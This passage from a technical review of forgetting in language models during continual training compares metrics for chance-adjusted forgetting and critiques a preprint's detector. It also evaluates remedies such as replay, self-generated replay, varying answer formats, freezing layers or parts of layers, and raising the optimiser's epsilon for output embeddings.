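Zheng and colleagues interpret the forgetting in both experiments as spurious, because the models forgot less when part of the network was frozen. But freezing weights can protect stored facts as well as task alignment, so this result doesn't show which of the two the models would otherwise have lost.

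### Comparing the same questions before and after

An average score can also hide losses, because each newly correct answer cancels out a forgotten one. Harmon and colleagues therefore compare the same questions before and after training. They define forgetting, *F*, as the share of all questions that a model got right before and wrong after. They then subtract an estimate of how much of this comes from guessing:

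$$F_{\text{chance}}=\frac{1-a_{\text{before}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{after}}),\qquad F_{\text{true}}=\max(F-F_{\text{chance}},\,0)$$

Here *a* is accuracy and *k* is the number of answer options. The fraction estimates the share of lucky guesses before training, assuming that a guessing model gets one question right for every *k* − 1 it gets wrong. The second factor is the share of wrong answers after training.

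Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 four-option questions right before training and 700 after, with 640 right both times. Accuracy has fallen by only 10 percentage points, but the model has lost 160 correct answers and gained 60, so *F* is 16%. The estimated share of lucky guesses is the 20% error rate before training divided by 3, or 6.7%. Multiplying this by the 30% error rate after training gives 2%, and subtracting that from *F* gives chance-adjusted forgetting of 14%.

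The paper's example mistakenly gives a chance-adjusted figure of about 6% for a model that falls from 80% to 70% with raw forgetting of 10%, but the formula gives 8%.

More seriously, the correction is probably too small. Suppose training changes nothing, and a model scores 80% both times. Under the paper's assumptions, 73.3% of its answers come from knowledge and the other 26.7% are guesses. It will guess right the first time and wrong the second on about 5% of all questions (26.7% × 1/4 × 3/4). The formula subtracts only 1.3 points because it uses the model's overall error rate (20%) instead of the error rate for guesses (75%). Nearly 4 points of apparent forgetting would remain.

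The researchers checked their results with a stricter count, which included a question only if two runs of the model agreed before training and two agreed after it. A model guessing among four options gets the same question right twice only one time in 16, so this removes many lucky guesses. The stricter count correlated closely with the original across benchmarks, which supports the comparisons between models and subjects more than the exact amounts.

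Harmon and colleagues call forgetting low below 10%, moderate from 10% to 20%, and high above 20%. Instruction tuning mostly caused low to moderate forgetting, which was worst in culture and general knowledge. Forgetting was consistently high in the OpenCodeReasoner models, which were trained on a large but narrow set of programming problems. Some of that loss may be due to answer format, since these models gave numbers instead of letters.

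The researchers point out that even after adjusting for chance, a model that appears to have forgotten something may still have the knowledge but fail to produce it. The method is still useful for choosing questions for a recovery test, because it identifies which answers were lost. That test would again need a control for guessing, since a model that guessed at random would appear to recover a quarter of the lost answers to four-option questions.

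### Why the shape of a curve can't settle the matter

A sudden drop and rebound in scores does not prove that forgetting was spurious, nor does a slow decline prove that it was genuine, because a score depends on both how much a model knows and how often it applies that knowledge. A model that knows 90% of the answers but applies its knowledge only half the time scores 45%, the same as a model that always applies its knowledge but still knows only 45% of the answers. Testing at more points in training produces more scores with the same ambiguity.

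Some models, including the biography model during Task 1 and OLMo when it learned about real products, retained a great deal of knowledge that their flat or falling curves did not show.

A rebound can also be misleading, because the model may have relearned the facts, as is possible with OpenLlama's medical answers, or gone back to guessing valid options, as may have happened with C-STANCE. Even a steady score may hide forgotten facts if the model has become better at giving answers in the required form.

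### Detecting spurious forgetting during training

The tests so far look for knowledge after a score has fallen. *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning*, a preprint by a single author at the company Shenzhen Sunline Tech, proposes a way to recognise spurious forgetting during training. It reports that a detector correctly identified the type of forgetting 86.2% to 90.6% of the time in experiments on four Qwen models with 1.7 to 32 billion weights.

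The detector relies on an alignment score *A*, which is the cosine similarity between the model's output scores and the correct answer. Alignment depth is the number of tokens in a row, counting from the start of the answer, for which this score is at least 0.7. The detector measures depth on old tasks every 100 training steps, so it needs some of the old data. It then calculates a reversibility score *R* and a spurious forgetting score *S*:

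$$R=0.4A+0.4C+0.2G,\qquad S=0.4(1-A)+0.4R+0.2\,\Delta P$$

*C* is the similarity between the old and new internal states, *G* is the size of the gradient, and Δ*P* is the drop in performance. The detector reports spurious forgetting when *R* and *S* both exceed 0.6 and the alignment depth is at most 5 tokens.

The preprint's example of a detected case doesn't satisfy this rule. It has an alignment score of 0.48, a gradient size of 0.12 and an accuracy of 68.3%. Even if the internal states had not changed (*C* = 1) and accuracy had started at 100%, *R* would be 0.62 and *S* only 0.52.

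The alignment score also has a basic flaw, which is that it can rise or fall while the model behaves exactly as before. Adding the same number to all of a model's output scores changes the cosine but not the model's predictions.

Alignment depth is also hard to interpret. The experiments used CLINC-150, in which a model identifies what a user wants, and 20 Newsgroups, in which it sorts posts by topic. Both require a category label, which is normally only a few tokens long, yet the preprint reports average depths of 12 to 14 tokens for models trained with its own method.

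The reported accuracy probably doesn't measure how well the detector can tell whether a model still has its knowledge. The author produced spurious forgetting by freezing the bottom 30% of a model's layers during training, and true forgetting by training the model for ten passes instead of three, with very little old data. The preprint describes no independent test of whether the knowledge had survived, so these two training methods apparently determined which answer counted as correct. A detector could therefore do well by recognising the effects of freezing or long training.

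Recovery was much faster in the supposedly spurious cases, taking 9 to 13 seconds compared with 115 to 168. But these are classification tasks, and the repair uses examples from the old task, so a fast recovery could be fast relearning. The preprint also prescribes different repairs for the two types, retraining only the output layer on 50 to 100 examples for spurious forgetting and replaying 20% of the old data for true forgetting. If the timing experiments used these repairs, that could account for much of the difference in recovery time.

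Some of the numbers are also inconsistent. In one test on a mixture of both types, the detector had a false positive rate of 3.2% and a false negative rate of 4.1%. If it was choosing between two types, its accuracy should have been about 96%, but the table lists 88.4%. The preprint also sets the threshold for *S* at the 75th percentile of spurious cases, so a detector that reports only cases above this threshold would miss three-quarters of the spurious cases.

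Finally, the preprint misdescribes the work it builds on. It credits Zheng and colleagues with finding that the harmful updates mainly affect the output layer, but they emphasised the bottom layers.

Monitoring old tasks during training is still sensible, and De Lange and colleagues showed how much end-of-task testing can miss. We could also test the claim that spurious forgetting is shallow by supplying the first few correct tokens of an answer and checking whether the model completes it, using a model that never learned the task as a control. To evaluate the detector, we would need to record its predictions during training and compare them with the results of recovery tests on separate facts.

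## How can spurious forgetting be prevented or repaired?

The recovery test also repairs the forgetting, but developers can use it only if they still have old data. They may need to repeat it after every new task, and it could damage what the model has just learned. Most researchers have therefore tried to prevent forgetting during the new training.

### Replaying old examples

Zheng and colleagues stored some of the Task 0 questions and used them to fill half of every batch in Task 1. With 20% of the questions stored, the model's final accuracy on Task 0 was 76.93%, compared with 11.18% without replay, and it still learned Task 1 almost perfectly. Even if it got every replayed question right, it must have answered at least 71% of the others correctly, so replay did more than refresh the replayed facts. Storing 50% of the questions raised accuracy only to 80.62%.

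With several old tasks, developers also have to decide how much of each to replay. Sun and colleagues replay more of the tasks whose instructions have become less effective. They measure this with perplexity (PPL), which is higher when a model finds a text less predictable:

$$\text{difficulty}=\frac{\mathrm{PPL}_{\text{after}}(\text{rationale}\mid\text{instruction})}{\mathrm{PPL}_{\text{before}}(\text{rationale})}$$

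An example's difficulty is the forgetful model's perplexity on the correct rationale when it sees the instruction, divided by the pre-forgetting model's perplexity on the same rationale without the instruction. Each old task's share of the replay data is its average difficulty divided by the sum of the averages for all old tasks. For example, three tasks with average difficulties of 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0 would get 20%, 30% and 50% of the replay data.

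The table shows average accuracy, in percent, after the last of the 15 tasks.

| Model | No replay | Equal shares | Shares by difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B | 20.73 | 64.13 | 65.99 |
| Qwen2-7B | 70.97 | 78.34 | 79.76 |
| Mistral-7B | 51.48 | 72.15 | 74.91 |
| Llama2-7B | 62.79 | 76.10 | 77.03 |
| Llama2-13B | 68.38 | 76.98 | 78.25 |

Replay with equal shares added 7 to 43 points, and choosing the shares by difficulty added only 1 to 3 more. InsCL, an earlier method that chooses shares by task similarity, did slightly better on Mistral-7B and slightly worse on Llama2-7B.

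The ratio is an imperfect measure of forgetting because only its numerator includes the instruction. If an instruction contains much of the wording that the rationale will use, the task will get a low difficulty score even if the model has forgotten it badly. Including the instruction in the denominator as well would avoid this. The mathematical argument for the ratio also relies on the assumption that an instruction never activates the wrong ability, but this does happen in pseudo forgetting.

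### Replaying the model's own text

Old data may be private or too large to keep. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, replace it with text that the model generates itself. Before training on a new task, they save a frozen copy of the model and use it to generate text. They then add a second term to the training loss:

$$L = L_{\text{new}}+\lambda L_{\text{replay}}$$

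The number λ sets the weight of the replay term. In the simpler version, the model trains on the generated text as if it were ordinary data. In the other, the replay term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities for each next token have moved from those of the frozen copy. If the copy gives "Paris" a probability of 70% and "Lyon" 20%, the KL penalty discourages changes to either probability, while the simpler version uses only the word the copy produced.

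The researchers first tried self-generated replay on a model with 2 million weights, which learned four tasks in turn: adding three-digit numbers, reversing their digits, sorting their digits and adding them modulo 1,000. The model kept all four tasks with replay, but without it lost each old task as it learned the next.

They then trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. To get replay text, they gave the model only the token that marks the start of a document. It produced text resembling its pretraining data, including the title of a clinical trial, a piece about Cinderella and some Python code. Using this text with the KL penalty almost entirely prevented the fall in scores on three tests of science and general knowledge. Documents from another model's pretraining data worked equally well with the penalty, but training on them as ordinary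 text made forgetting worse.

Zheng and colleagues had much less success with LAMOL, an older method that trains a model to generate questions and answers for replay. On the biography data, it kept only 18.91% of Task 0. Fewer than a fifth of the generated examples were properly formed, distinct and consistent with the real data. The kind of knowledge may explain much of the difference, since almost any addition problem a model invents is good practice, whereas an invented birthday is false.

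Replay also can't help much when a model has no room for new knowledge. Marek and colleagues pretrained a model with 6 million weights on about 17,000 tokens of English and Spanish text per weight. It could then improve its Spanish only by getting worse at English, even with the KL penalty. A model pretrained on 20 tokens per weight could improve its Spanish without getting worse at English.

The method takes extra computing to generate the text and process it during training. But it also allows a higher learning rate, which shortens training but would otherwise cause more forgetting. Most of the evidence comes from models with fewer than 50 million weights.

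### Varying the answer format

If training on a single answer format causes the forgetting, developers can vary the format within each new task. In *SEFE*, Chen and colleagues rewrite part of each task's data from its original style into four others, so that each task covers five styles: yes or no, multiple choice, short answer, brief explanation and detailed explanation. A question with the answer "umbrella" might become a multiple-choice question with three wrong options, or ask whether "umbrella" is correct. Rewriting 10% of the data puts 2.5% in each new style. The method needs no examples from earlier tasks, but it needs another model to write the wrong options and explanations.

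The table gives average strict accuracies, in percent, for LLaVA-1.5 trained with LoRA on the eight image tasks. The last column averages the scores on all tasks learned so far, measured after each stage of training.

| Data rewritten | Just after learning | At the end | Throughout training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.21 | 41.59 | 39.53 |
| 10% | 65.82 | 46.93 | 58.61 |
| 20% | 68.13 | 47.88 | 59.71 |
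| 40% | 70.09 | 47.80 | 59.22 |
| 80% | 63.93 | 46.85 | 58.64 |

Rewriting 10% of the data raised the final score by 5.3 points, but the score just after learning fell by 4.4 points. Nearly half of the apparent reduction in forgetting therefore came from the model learning less initially. The researchers chose 20% as their default.

The gain was much larger throughout training, at 19 points. This is probably because the sequence ends with two tasks that are answered with a word or phrase, like most of the earlier ones. By the final test, the ordinary model may already have recovered from its worst formatting errors.

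Chen and colleagues add a second step, RegLoRA, meant to protect the knowledge itself. It finds the 2% of positions in each weight matrix that an earlier task changed most, and penalises later changes there. With 20% of the data rewritten, adding RegLoRA raised the final score from 47.88% to 58.57%. But the penalty discourages every kind of change at those positions, including output shifts, so the gain doesn't show that the model would otherwise have lost facts.

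### Freezing the bottom layers

Zheng and colleagues prefer to freeze the input embeddings and the bottom layers. On the biography data, freezing seven layers and stopping once Task 1 accuracy passed 99% kept 44.22% of Task 0. This method requires no old data and updates less than half of the weights, but it is much less effective than replay. Freezing more layers reduced the early collapse but slowed learning and increased forgetting late in training.

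They also tried freezing on TRACE, on the edited facts in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and on the Concept-1K facts in Pythia-410M. The table shows average scores in percent after the last task.

| Frozen layers | TRACE | Edited facts | Concept-1K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.38 | 62.47 | 35.98 |
| Bottom 1, after the first task | 47.84 | 70.88 | 37.00 |
| Bottom 2, after the first task | 48.78 | 70.65 | 42.18 |
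| Bottom 3, after the first task | 50.33 | 56.31 | 39.64 |
| Bottom 3, from the start | 53.20 | 53.75 | 33.74 |
| Bottom 6, from the start | 51.91 | 51.49 | 30.27 |

The best number of layers to freeze depends on how much the model has to learn. TRACE mostly requires abilities and formats that an instruction-tuned model already has, so the bottom layers don't need to change. The other two tests add thousands of facts in an unfamiliar question format. Freezing many layers leaves fewer weights to store those facts, and freezing them from the start also makes the format harder to learn.

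Freezing six layers also kept LLaMa-2-7B-Chat refusing almost all harmful requests after it was fine-tuned on the ten obedience examples. It complied with 1.15% of the requests, compared with 99.80% without freezing. The low rate could also mean that the model learned little from those examples.

Three other established methods did worse than freezing on the biography data, even at their best settings that kept Task 1 accuracy above 99%.

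Elastic weight consolidation estimates how important each weight is to the old task and penalises changes to the important ones. It kept only 13.48% of Task 0. It did not rate the bottom layers as especially important, and a stronger penalty lowered accuracy on both tasks.

A task vector is the difference between two saved copies of a model's weights. Zheng and colleagues subtracted part of the weight change from earlier in Task 1, hoping to reverse the loss of alignment. Task 0 accuracy was then 22.60%, or 30.75% if they let Task 1 accuracy fall to about 96%. This method searches along the path of ordinary training, where they found no good solution for both tasks.

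The gradient projection method averaged the direction of the first 150 steps over ten runs, then removed that direction from every update in a new training run. It kept 13.34%. The early updates differ so much between runs that blocking their average direction leaves many other directions that can undo the alignment.

### Training only some parts of each layer

Zhu and colleagues select parts of every layer instead of whole layers. In the table, "learning" is the average gain on each new task right after training on it, and the last column is the change on the eight general benchmarks at the end of training. Both are in percentage points, averaged over three task orders for LLaVA-OneVision.

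| Weights trained | Learning | General benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Whole language model | +31.8 | −23.3 |
| Attention | +24.9 | −0.6 |
| Attention, except its output matrix | +14.9 | +0.2 |
| Feed-forward blocks | +31.1 | −15.7 |
| Feed-forward blocks, except their output matrices | +30.5 | −2.1 |

A feed-forward block, also called an MLP, has three matrices in these models. Two detect patterns in the internal state, and the third, the output matrix, writes the result back:

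$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)=W_{\text{down}}\big(\phi(W_{\text{gate}}x)\odot W_{\text{up}}x\big)$$

Here φ is a fixed non-linear function and ⊙ multiplies two lists of numbers position by position. *W*<sub>down</sub> is the matrix the researchers froze to limit the model's shift toward numbers during training on counting. Over all five tasks, freezing it removed most of the damage and reduced learning by less than one point.

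However, writing to the internal state isn't harmful in itself. The attention output matrix writes to the same state, but freezing it prevented less than one point of loss on the general benchmarks and reduced learning by 10 points.

The pattern mostly held in two other models. Training only attention lowered LLaVA-NeXT's general score by 7.7 points, while training the whole language model lowered it by 35.9. In Qwen2.5-VL, training only attention raised the score by 0.6 points, while training the whole language model lowered it by 24.6. Training only attention needs no old data or extra modules and ran slightly faster than LoRA. However, it usually teaches the model somewhat less than training the whole language model does.

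### Slowing the embeddings of unused tokens

In *A Deafening Silence* (October 2026), Han, Song and Park trained models on Korean text and measured how much worse they became at predicting English and code. They found that much of this forgetting came from changes to the output embeddings of tokens that rarely appeared in the Korean text. A model compares a token's output embedding, which is a list of numbers, with its internal state to score that token as the next word.

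The gradient for the output embedding of token *t* is

$$\big(p_t-\mathbf{1}[t=y]\big)\,h$$

where *p<sub>t</sub>* is the token's probability, *h* is the internal state, and the term in square brackets is 1 if *t* is the right answer and 0 otherwise. An English word that never appears in the Korean text is always a wrong answer, so every step pushes its score down a little. Nothing pushes it back up.

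These pushes are tiny, but the usual optimisers, Adam and AdamW, enlarge them. Both divide a running average of the gradient by a measure of its typical size plus a small constant ε, normally 10<sup>−8</sup>. At that setting, a weight whose gradient is always 5 × 10<sup>−8</sup> moves at 5/6 of the full learning rate. With ε at 10<sup>−4</sup>, it moves at about 0.05% of that rate. Han and colleagues raise ε for the output embeddings only, which nearly stops updates to embeddings with tiny gradients and slows updates to those of common tokens much less.

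Raising ε removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting in seven models with 410 million to 12 billion weights, and generally did not reduce how much Korean they learned. It adds no computation and requires no old data. However, in two of six runs with Pythia-410M, it prevented little forgetting and the model learned less Korean. It also works well with replay. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, replaying 1% old data removed 28% of the forgetting, raising ε removed 70%, and doing both removed 80%.

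The method has to be applied during training, because subtracting the unused tokens' shared drift afterward recovered less than 5% of the loss. The researchers think other changes in the same embeddings compensated for the drift, because removing those changes instead of the drift made forgetting 1.6 to 2.4 times worse.

### Where does the damage arise?

Zheng and colleagues trace the damage to the bottom layers, Zhu and colleagues to the feed-forward output matrices, and Han and colleagues to the output embeddings. Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the disagreement.

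Han and colleagues show that the training data can change where the damage arises in the same model. When they trained Pythia-410M on English instructions, freezing the feed-forward blocks removed 28% of the forgetting and raising ε removed 15%. With Korean instructions, freezing the feed-forward blocks removed 8% and raising ε removed 30%. Freezing attention removed 43% of the forgetting in the Korean case, while freezing all the output embeddings removed none, so the output embeddings do not fully explain the forgetting even with Korean instructions.

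Unused tokens were less likely to cause problems in the other two studies. Both biography tasks take the invented people's attributes from the same lists, so the new answers use most of the tokens that the old ones need. In the image experiments, counting made number tokens too likely, and the researchers froze the output embeddings, so they could not have found damage to them.

When Han and colleagues froze the bottom six layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B during Korean training, forgetting became slightly worse and the model learned 11% less. This seems to contradict the biography results, but Zheng and colleagues used a different model and also froze the input embeddings. Qwen2.5-0.5B uses the same table for input and output embeddings, so their full method would have frozen the weights that Han and colleagues consider most important.

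A successful remedy doesn't show where the damage is either, because freezing one part of a network changes what the other parts learn. Testing all three remedies on the same models and tasks would show whether the accounts really conflict.

### Which remedies preserve access?

A remedy may reduce forgetting by keeping knowledge accessible, by preventing its loss, or both. The clearest evidence that remedies preserve access comes from the biography data. After ordinary training, the recovery test still recovered 96% of the answers, so the model had lost very few facts. Preventing this loss could explain only a small part of the 66 points gained from replay or the 33 gained from freezing.

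Similar evidence supports varying the answer format. On ScienceQA, it raised the strict score of the fully fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 to about the level of its earlier lenient score, so the gain apparently came from giving answers in a usable form rather than from new knowledge. Training only attention also prevents a drop that is at least partly spurious, since much of the performance lost after training on counting returned when the models were next trained on medical questions.

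The evidence for the other remedies shows only that they reduce forgetting overall. The old-task examples that Sun and colleagues replay may teach the model those tasks again. Marek and colleagues' KL penalty keeps predictions from changing, whatever the cause. Higher TRACE scores after freezing could reflect preserved access, protected knowledge or both.

Han and colleagues measure how well a model predicts text, not whether it has kept its knowledge. Removing one direction from each weight update restored most of the lost facts in OLMo, but Han and colleagues' edits to the output embeddings recovered almost nothing. Some of the damage may therefore be genuine forgetting, or it may need a different repair. Briefly retraining the Korean-trained models on some English facts and testing them on unrelated ones would help distinguish these possibilities.
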